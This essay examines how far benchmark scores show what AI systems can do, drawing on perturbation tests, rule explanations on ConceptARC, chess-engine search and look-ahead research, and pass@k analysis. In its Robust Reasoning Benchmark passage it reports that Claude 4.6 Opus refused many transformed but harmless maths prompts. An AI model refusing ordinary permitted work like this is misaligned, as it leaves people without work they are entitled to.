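People also infer from a failure that an ability is missing, and this inference can be just as weak. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity, from performance, what a person or system does when tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form and has made a slip.

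*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines, with examples from infants and chimpanzees. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists show them objects that appear to float, they stare for longer, as if surprised. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees can't form the sounds of English, so researchers tried to teach one of them, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the capacity itself.

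Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions, a definition that does not refer to knowledge. They complain that researchers readily accept that a language model can succeed without competence but forget that a competent one can fail.

Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing a model's grammar. In the first, a tester shows the model two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asks it to reply with the number of the better one. In the second, the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results. A model may therefore give the grammatical sentence a higher probability but still fail the first test because it handles the numbered question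 badly.

Millière and Rathkopf describe two other incidental causes of failure. A model may have too few reasoning tokens to solve a problem, and allowing it more can let it succeed. One process inside the network may also interfere with another. For example, Nanda and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo a fixed number and found that it had learned a general method while memorised answers were still worsening its results on new questions.

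In the invented example, incidental obstacles would make a failure weaker evidence against the general procedure. Suppose the altered questions come in a confusing format, so that the probability of failing is 0.6 for a model with the general procedure and 0.9 under the other original hypothesis. A failure then lowers the probability of the general procedure from 0.53 to 0.43, instead of to 0.11.

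A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to tell whether an obstacle is incidental. Webb and colleagues had reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Lewis and Mitchell then set similar puzzles using an alphabet with some letters reordered. People did about as well as on the originals, while the GPT models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without tools. This defence is reasonable only if it leads to a further test, since otherwise any failure could be explained away. If the defence is right, a model that can run a program to do the counting should solve the altered puzzles. If it doesn't, the defence fails, as it did for Nim.

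A very low score can be evidence that someone knows the answers. Schulz and Scheuber describe how clinicians detect patients who underperform on purpose, using a memory test with two options per question. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing. On 50 questions, a person who guesses will get ten or fewer right only about once in 84,000 attempts, so a score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

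### Altering the questions

The best-known test with altered questions is GSM-Symbolic, which builds on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths word problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of these problems into templates and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They reported lower scores on the new versions across 25 models, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Adding a single clause to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to the summary in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026).

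Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models and got a much less uniform result. If one version of a problem is hard for a model, the others probably are too, so fifty versions are not fifty independent pieces of evidence. To account for this, they estimated a separate baseline difficulty for each of the 100 templates. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change, and for five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to Mirzadeh and colleagues' claim, and adjusting for this removed the significance in half of the remaining cases.

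This undermines the blanket conclusion about reasoning, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models have a general procedure. With only 100 original problems, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so the comparison could easily miss a small drop. The retest also leaves out the harder versions with extra clauses.

Changing the numbers in a problem guards against recall of stored answers, which would now be wrong. A model might still have memorised the steps of the solution and put the new numbers into them, or it might use a shortcut that works with any numbers.

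In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, without changing the mathematics. They applied 13 transformations, such as reversing the order of the words, writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid, or mixing its words with those of another problem. Each prompt explained how to recover the original. Of the eight models tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept their accuracy. The five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost up to 54% on average across the transformations and up to 100% on some of them. Claude 4.6 Opus did badly because it refused to answer many of the transformed prompts, and refusals are little evidence of mathematical ability or the lack of it.

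Success on the test counts against a process that depends on the exact wording of a problem. It is weaker evidence against contamination than it may seem, because the answers stay the same, and a model that decodes the text can recognise a familiar problem and recall its answer. Failure is also ambiguous, because the model may have trouble with the decoding rather than the problem. To examine this, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in a single prompt and scored only the last. The open-weight models did worse on it after working through the others, so some of their losses on transformed problems may come from the long work of decoding.

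Other tests on school mathematics also give mixed results. *GSM-SEM* (2026) presents a program that writes new versions of problems on every run, so they cannot all have been in the training data. Fourteen models scored consistently lower on these versions. The program keeps the original answers, though, so a model that recognises a problem could still recall its answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* reports that stronger models handled most changes of wording and format well, and that only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the researchers added distracting material.

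A benchmark's average score can stay stable even when a change to the questions affects a model's answers. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites a study that added irrelevant context to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median change in the overall score was about 0.7 percentage points in either direction, while the typical change on an individual question was almost 7 points. Gains on some questions had cancelled losses on others, so a tester who wants to know whether a process is sensitive to context needs the results for each question.

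### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Another way to separate the intended process from a shortcut is to ask the system what rule it applied. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles related to ARC but simpler. Each puzzle has a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has 30 puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "above and below".

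The researchers gave the puzzles to three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the finished grid and the rule in words. They classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or incorrect. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. The models received the colours as code numbers, and Claude's rule was to choose the second smallest of the numbers that occur least often. This rule fits the examples and happens to give the right grid, but it depends on the arbitrary numbering of the colours.

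Given the puzzles as numbers, a medium reasoning budget and the ability to run Python programs, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right. People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73%. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about another 19% of the rules that came with people's correct grids. If all of those were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, though this is an extreme assumption. Beger and colleagues also concede that people might use similar shortcuts if they received the puzzles as numbers, which nobody has tried.

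When the models received images instead, the scores understated how well they inferred the rules. Only 29.2% of o3's grids were correct, but 40.0% of its rules were the intended ones, because it often found the right rule and then failed to produce the correct grid.

The study shows that a correct grid doesn't establish that the model used the intended concept. If the model also states the intended rule, a shortcut is less likely, provided the model used that rule. The grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. Asking for a rule does little to exclude contamination, because the training data could have included a description of the puzzle. Across three runs on 48 puzzles, each model's stated rules fell into the same class every time for only about 55% of the puzzles, so the study's percentages describe tendencies rather than fixed strategies.

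### Comparing mistakes

Beger and colleagues had to check that their classifications didn't depend on who made them. Four people independently classified 192 rules, and on average any two of them agreed on 84.8%. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average kappa for the four people was 0.70.

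The same formula can measure error consistency, the extent to which two systems fail on the same questions. Agreement now means that both systems are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2).$$

For two systems that each get 40 out of 50, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The scores are equal in every row of this invented comparison, but kappa is different:

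| Questions that both get wrong | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

A low kappa between two systems is evidence that they work differently, but only if each system's results are consistent across runs. A model that has an 80% chance of getting each question right will make different mistakes on each run, so two of its runs would have a kappa near 0. The tester therefore has to run each system more than once and compare the kappa between the two systems with the kappa between runs of the same system.

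A high kappa rules out much less, because some questions are hard for almost any process and two models trained on the same data may have the same gaps. The three calculators had a kappa of 1 even though they used different methods. A tester who also records the wrong answers can distinguish processes that kappa cannot. Neither kappa nor a comparison of wrong answers is much use near the top of a benchmark, because a system that makes one mistake in 50 questions has hardly any errors to compare.

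### Training the system on a new task

Two systems may answer every question in the same way and still learn differently from new examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of a model's inductive bias, which is its tendency towards some rules over others when a few examples fit many possible rules. The researchers give a trained model small amounts of data from new tasks and examine how it extrapolates from them.

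Their main experiment concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of gravitation that also applied to other problems:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would end up with something like Newton's mechanics.

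Researchers trained a network of 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. They then made 100 small datasets in which the correct output was a simple function of the quantities that matter in Newton's mechanics (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They trained the network further on these datasets and compared its predictions with those of a model that received the quantities directly. The network often gave similar predictions for orbits with very different masses, positions and velocities, and different predictions for orbits where these were nearly the same.

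The researchers also trained the network to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for a formula that summarised its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A program of this kind will return some formula for almost any data, so these formulas are best read as a sign that no single law fits the predictions. From the comparison model's predictions, the program found the correct law in every sample.

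In a similar test, networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello predicted a legal next move at least about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network seemed to have kept enough information about the board to predict the next move, which was all the original task required.

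The orbit experiment counts against the hypothesis that the network uses Newton's mechanics whenever it is given a related task. Accurate forecasts of positions could not have provided this evidence, because Kepler's ellipses give the same forecasts. But the network might contain some of the relevant quantities in a form that a little further training fails to exploit, so poor performance might not show a lack of competence. The experiment also doesn't identify the procedure the network uses. Vafa and colleagues suggest a collection of narrow rules, which their evidence is consistent with but doesn't establish.

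The result is also specific to one kind of training. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a similar network can learn the Newtonian model if its designers build in simple assumptions, for example that space is smooth and that recent positions matter most. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into about 7,000 separate tokens, so their network had to learn from the data that neighbouring tokens represent neighbouring places.

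### From process to future behaviour

Reynolds argues that even if several such tests leave only one plausible process, concluding that the system will also do well in practice requires separate evidence. He uses "projectibility" for whether someone is justified in extending a result from particular observed cases to particular unobserved ones.

He starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defined "grue" so that it applies to emeralds examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all others if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds examined later. Benchmark results are ambiguous in the same way. A model's correct answers to legal questions might show "general legal reasoning" or only "answering legal questions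 when the relevant text is supplied". Both descriptions fit the test results equally well, but they lead to different predictions about how the model will do when a lawyer asks it to find the current law.

Evidence about process doesn't fill this gap. Sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations, or invented content, because the tools retrieve documents from trusted databases. That description of how the tools work may have been true, but when Magesh and colleagues tested them, tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. Similarly, a model that reasons well about law could fail in a product whose search function misses the most important case.

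Reliable behaviour does not show what process produced it. Reynolds imagines a law firm that tests an AI assistant on 200 of its own requests about whether termination clauses are enforceable. The assistant's drafts contain serious defects in 38 cases, and only one memo is still defective after lawyers review them. For requests about notice periods, 18 of 200 memos are still defective after review. The firm could sensibly allow the assistant for termination clauses and refuse it for notice periods, without knowing how the model produces its drafts. The results would not show whether the developer's benchmark score predicts defects, because the firm tested only one system. It would have to test several systems with different scores on the same requests to find out.

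## Whether high performance requires a broad search

Altered questions and comparisons of errors can provide evidence that a system did not rely on recall or a shortcut, but they reveal little about how many possibilities it considered. People often infer that number from the difficulty of the problem.

1. A hard problem has an enormous number of possible answers, and very few of them are right.
2. The system regularly finds a right one.
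3. A system can find a rare right answer only by considering many of the others.

Therefore the system considered many possible answers.

Premise 1 is often true. A chess position has about 30 legal moves on average, so there are about $30^6 = 729$ million possible sequences of six moves. Benchmarks test premise 2. Premise 3 is false as a general claim, because someone can find a ten-digit telephone number by looking it up, without considering the roughly ten billion others.

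### Good guesses in place of many guesses

Suppose a system draws candidate answers independently, each with a probability $q$ of being right, and always recognises a right answer when it has one. After $n$ candidates, its chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - (1-q)^n.$$

A system that guesses blindly among a million possibilities needs about 2.3 million draws for a 90% chance of finding the correct one. If training has raised $q$, the chance that a single draw is correct, to 1%, the system needs 230 draws, and if $q$ is 50%, it needs four. A score of 90% is compatible with all three cases, so a tester can't infer the number of draws, $n$, from that score without separate evidence about $q$.

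Breadth can also make up for poor guesses, but only if the system can judge its candidates reliably. Suppose the check accepts one wrong answer in a thousand. For the blind guesser, wrong answers that pass the check will then outnumber right ones by about a thousand to one, so the first answer it accepts has only about a 0.1% chance of being right. For the system with a $q$ of 50%, that chance is 99.9%. Broad search therefore works best where candidates can be checked quickly and exactly, as with a combination lock or a checkmate.

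### Billions of positions against millions

Even a broad search depends on good guesses about what to try first. Stockfish, which has been among the strongest chess engines for years, uses a method called alpha-beta search. It looks ahead, scores the positions at the end of each line, and assumes that each side will choose its best move. Suppose White already has a move that keeps the game level, and Black can answer a second move by winning White's queen. Stockfish can drop the second move without examining Black's other replies. With 30 legal moves in every position, a full search six moves deep would score 729 million final positions, but alpha-beta would need only 53,999 if it always tried the best move first.

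AlphaZero, a program by the company DeepMind, relies much more on learned judgement. A neural network gives each move a prior probability and estimates the chances of winning from a position. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then explores one line after another. At each position it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q_a + C\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}.$$

$Q_a$ is the average result of the lines explored so far after move $a$, and $P_a$ is the network's prior probability for that move. The search has tried the move $n_a$ times, out of $N$ tries for all moves in that position. $C$ sets the amount of exploration. The second term starts high for moves the network favours and shrinks as the search tries them, so the search eventually tries other moves.

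*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. A later account (DeepMind, 2018) gives 60,000 and roughly 60 million. At one minute per move, the 2017 figures amount to about 4.8 million positions against 4.2 billion. AlphaZero won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match was not a controlled comparison of search methods, but it shows that one program can outplay another while examining almost 900 times fewer positions. AlphaZero still examined millions of positions per move, so the match is not evidence that a program can play chess well without search.

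The number of positions is also a poor measure of breadth, because a program can examine millions of positions down a few lines. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, tested two engines on a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, a famous composed position in which White can force checkmate in 15 moves. One was Stockfish. The other was Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. After 60 million positions Leela had not found the mate. It had spent 92.5% of them on a single first move, a knight's capture on e3, and 7.4% on the winning first move, so everything else received about 0.1%. (The capture is missing from the paper's own list of Leela's five best moves, which is odd for a move that took up most of the search.)

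The network had given the two moves prior probabilities of 15.8% and 7.4%. If the search had rated them equally good, the formula would have divided the positions between them at about 2.1 to 1. The actual ratio was 12.5 to 1, because the winning line looks bad until the search reaches the end of the mating sequence.

Stockfish's broad search found the mate in about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor, starting with a move that Leela's learned judgement had undervalued. When Maharaj and colleagues gave both engines that first move, however, Leela's judgement let it find the rest after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million, roughly 90 times as many. This is one puzzle, composed to be deceptive, and both engines have changed since.

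Stockfish has since traded some speed for more accurate evaluation. Version 12 replaced its handwritten scoring rules with a small neural network. In a test position in *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), its speed fell from about 7.5 million positions a second to 4.6 million. The network was trained to predict the score that the old rules would give after a moderately deep search, so some of the search now takes place before the game. Maharaj and colleagues therefore describe the network as a kind of multiplier of search depth.

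*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Elo ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela as of April 2026. A lead of 208 points predicts that Stockfish would score about 77% of the available points against Leela. Stockfish, which searches faster and more broadly, is ahead again, but its lead can't be credited to breadth alone because its evaluation of positions also improved.

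### How masters choose a move

Human players examine far fewer positions than either engine. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while choosing a move. Masters considered about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and looked about as far ahead, but they were much better at finding the right moves to consider. Psychologists who built on his work concluded that recognising familiar patterns usually keeps a player's search below a hundred positions.

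If chess masters don't need much search, they should still play well with little time to think. Gobet and Simon examined matches in which the world champion Garry Kasparov played between four and eight strong opponents at once, and judged that the quality of his play fell only slightly. Chabris and Hearst have disputed this reading.

De Groot's finding also depends on the positions he used. Campitelli and Gobet gave players very complex positions and found that stronger players searched more, both in depth and in number of positions, sometimes ten times as much as in earlier studies. They suggest that experts adapt, relying on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and calculating extensively when a position requires it and they have time. If so, we can't infer how broadly a player searched before a particular move, even if we know how strong the player is.

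### A strong player with no search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) tried to build a program that plays chess without search. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and chooses the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's replies.

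Against people in fast games on the website Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site its rating was only 2299, so "grandmaster level" partly reflects who was playing. The researchers also compared it with engines that they ran with and without tree search:

| System | Tree search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
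|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Network trained on Stockfish's estimates | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

On the puzzles, the network trained on Stockfish's estimates did about as well as AlphaZero with search. Someone who saw only those two scores could not tell which system had searched. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the network's score, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The two systems did differ in the tournament, where AlphaZero with search was 171 points ahead.

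The table also suggests that turning search off is a better way to find out how much a system depends on it. Without search, Leela loses 566 Elo points but still solves 88.6% of the puzzles, so tree search wasn't necessary for most of them.

Ruoss and colleagues call their program "searchless" because it contains no explicit search through future positions. This does not establish what happens inside the network. The network plays well without a tree search partly because it was trained on estimates from billions of searches by Stockfish. It also evaluates all of the roughly 30 legal moves before choosing one. On the definition used here, producing candidates and evaluating them, this is a search that covers every move but goes only one move deep.

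### Look-ahead inside a network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's network without its tree search. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They call the rook's move the third move because they count Black's reply.

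If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the best move. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the network as it processed the original. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

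They also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Removing only the connection between those two squares, out of the component's 4,096, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing all the others at once. They then trained a simple program to read the square of the third move from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of program applied to a network with random weights.

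This is good evidence that the network represents the player's next move and uses it to choose the present one. The program was not instructed to look ahead, so the absence of search in its code does not settle whether the network does something similar. Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. They also selected difficult puzzles that the network gets right, so the result may not hold for ordinary positions.

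In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined how the network handles alternatives, using 609 puzzles in which it gave each of two good lines of play a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more probable, as one would expect if the network compares the lines by their later moves. He also found traces of the fifth move and, much more weakly, the seventh. Because the puzzles contained only two lines by design, they can't show whether the network ever compares ten, and Cruz accepts that he can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

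In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated the computation in a newer Leela network with simpler components and traced which of them contributed to each candidate move. They report that the computations for different moves run largely in parallel. In one position, White could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, against 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for another queen move. They attribute this to the network giving too much weight to defence. The parallel computation is some evidence of breadth within a single pass. But the network's last stage calculates a separate score for each move from its starting and finishing squares, so the design alone would produce some of this separation.

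Look-ahead can also occur without determining the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's final output stage to the activations after each earlier layer to see which move the network would have chosen had it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found also appeared in these puzzles, though with somewhat smaller effects. In 87.3% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the final move was usually a quieter one.

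Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was responsible. They adjusted the activations so that the network placed less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had lost. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved. Whether an answer is right or wrong is therefore only weak evidence of whether the network looked ahead. Given enough time, the full engine's tree search recovers most of the lost puzzles, so search outside the network can make up for a failure inside it.

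### The limit on a single pass

The chess results concern what one network learned. Nwadike and colleagues offer a general argument about what any single pass can do. They write search as a series of states. Starting from the input $x$, the system computes

$$s_1 = f_1(x), \quad s_2 = f_2(s_1), \quad \dots, \quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1}),$$

and chooses each operation $f_t$ in the light of the previous state. It stops at the first step $k$ at which a test $H(x, s_k)$ finds that it has reached the goal.

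This definition concerns the length of a computation more than its breadth. Suppose a program tries all 10,000 codes on a four-digit lock in a fixed order and reports at the end which one worked. Nwadike and colleagues would not count this as search, even though it covers every possibility, because neither the program's next step nor its stopping point depends on an intermediate result.

The argument that a fixed number of layers limits a single pass comes from complexity theory. Under certain assumptions about numerical precision, one pass through a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. These are the functions computable by circuits with a fixed number of layers, in which each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on and the number of gates grows only moderately with the size of the input. Most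 computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems solvable in a reasonable number of sequential steps lie outside this class.

In one task, a ball is hidden under one of five cups, and a model must work out the ball's final position from a list of swaps. Following the swaps one at a time takes one step per swap, so a model with a fixed number of layers is expected to fail once the list is long enough.

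A sequence of cup swaps may have to be very long before a network with a fixed number of layers can't track it. Two swaps in a row can be combined into a single rearrangement of the cups, and so can two rearrangements. Eight swaps become four rearrangements, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight. If a network could do one round per layer, 15 layers would be enough for $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ swaps. The theoretical limit applies to inputs of unbounded length, whereas a chessboard always has 64 squares, so the limit is consistent with a 15-layer network looking seven moves ahead.

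The limit also doesn't rule out a broad search. Trying all 10,000 codes takes many operations, but none depends on another, so a wide enough network could do them in parallel. A pass can also use the results of a search done in training, as Ruoss and colleagues' network does.

A written reasoning trace loosens this limit. In an idealised analysis that Nwadike and colleagues cite, a transformer allowed $t(n)$ tokens for an input of length $n$ can carry out any computation that a standard model of a computer completes in $t(n)$ steps. They add that the number of steps must not be fixed in advance. Every commercial model has a maximum output length, so strictly none meets this condition, but the maximum only matters for problems that reach it.

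Good performance can therefore be evidence of how many steps a system takes. If a system reliably tracks the ball through lists of every length tested, it is probably doing more sequential work on the longer lists. But tracking the ball doesn't require considering alternatives, so a perfect score would not be evidence of a broad search.

### Which system the score belongs to

Chess researchers can test Leela's network with or without its tree search. Published scores for language models usually come from a model combined with other software, and it isn't always clear what a conclusion about "the system" refers to.

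ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Suppose a model scores 63% with a standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 100% with a second harness, which the model's developer designed to manage what stays in the model's input. Only the 63% would be comparable with other models' scores under the standard harness.

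The model's parameters can't explain the 37-point difference, since they are the same in both tests. It would be badly misleading to conclude from the lower score that the model can't work out these games. The higher score measures the model and its memory software together. We can't tell from either score how many hypotheses about the rules the system tried. Better memory might have let the system explore more hypotheses, or spared it from repeating experiments whose results it had lost, and either could raise the score. A record of the moves in each game would help to separate these explanations.

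The number of attempts matters in the same way. In another invented case, a model solves 2 of 68 open mathematical problems under a fixed budget and 5 across all attempts, so its score is 3% or 7%, depending on which attempts count. Both figures can be correct. The first measures what the model achieves with a stated amount of work, and the second measures what it has achieved so far, which can only rise as people keep trying.

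A system that solves more problems when given more attempts isn't necessarily searching more broadly. Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent 10% chance of success. Ten attempts then have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, even if they all follow the same approach and fail only because of calculation slips. If the approach is wrong, repeating it won't help, and the system needs a different idea. The number of problems solved doesn't show whether the extra successes came from repeating one approach or from trying different ones.

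A published score should come with the token budget, the number of attempts, the rule for choosing among them, and the harness. Without these, two scores may measure different combinations of model, software and effort. Even with these details, the amount of computing doesn't show how broad the search was. A model could use 100,000 tokens on one long line of reasoning, a hundred different approaches of 1,000 tokens each, or a hundred versions of the same approach. Similarly, people can produce equally long lists of ideas by staying with one theme or by moving between many.

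Spending and results were only loosely connected on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the benchmark. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per task when it made its breakthrough, while GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% a year later at about $12 per task. The paper attributes much of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel, so a high score did not require as many attempts as o3 had used. A network with only 7 million parameters reached 45% by repeatedly revising its internal representation of each puzzle. ARC-AGI-1 was also vulnerable to brute force, in which a program tries large numbers of possible rules. The benchmark has therefore rewarded both broad search and repeated improvement of one answer, and the price per task does not show which of them produced a given score.

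## Accuracy and coverage under repeated sampling

One system may outperform another when each gets a single attempt at every problem, but fall behind when each gets fifty. Researchers use such reversals to argue about whether training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve.

### From one attempt to many

The formula for drawing candidates in a search also applies to repeated attempts at a problem. A model that solves it with probability $p$ in each independent attempt has a chance of $1-(1-p)^k$ of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts. Averaging this over the $N$ problems of a benchmark gives

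$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

The tester doesn't know $p_i$ but can draw $n$ answers to the problem and count the correct ones, $c$. Substituting $c/n$ for $p_i$ gives too low a result on average. The formula flattens as $p_i$ rises, so overestimating $p_i$ raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With $p_i = 0.1$ and five answers, the true pass@5 is 0.41, but this method averages 0.30.

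The standard estimator, which Chen and colleagues (2021) used to test models that write code, avoids the problem by counting groups of answers. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ answers, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those groups contain only wrong ones. The share of groups with at least one correct answer is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction of groups of $k$ answers that contain a correct one is an unbiased estimate of the chance that $k$ attempts include a success, because each group is itself a set of $k$ independent attempts. If one of ten sampled answers is correct and $k$ is 5, the estimate is $1 - 126/252 = 0.5$, since the correct answer belongs to half of the groups. When fewer than $k$ answers are wrong, every group contains a correct one and the estimate is 1.

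Two hypothetical systems attempt a benchmark of ten problems. System A always solves the same four and never solves the others. System B has a 0.1 probability of solving each problem.

| Attempts, $k$ | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| System B | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

A's pass@1 is 0.4, four times B's, but B's pass@k overtakes A's at k = 5. A third system with a 0.4 probability of solving every problem would match A's pass@1 and have a pass@5 of 0.92. The full pass@k curve therefore shows how a system's chances of success are spread across problems, which pass@1 alone does not show. B's lead at five attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which of its answers is right.

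### The dispute over reinforcement learning

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with RLVR, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check, with their base models, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt ($k = 1$), but the base models solved more at large $k$. According to Yang's summary in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), at most 1% of the problems in AIME 2024 and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, were solved only by the trained models. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and doesn't add new ones.

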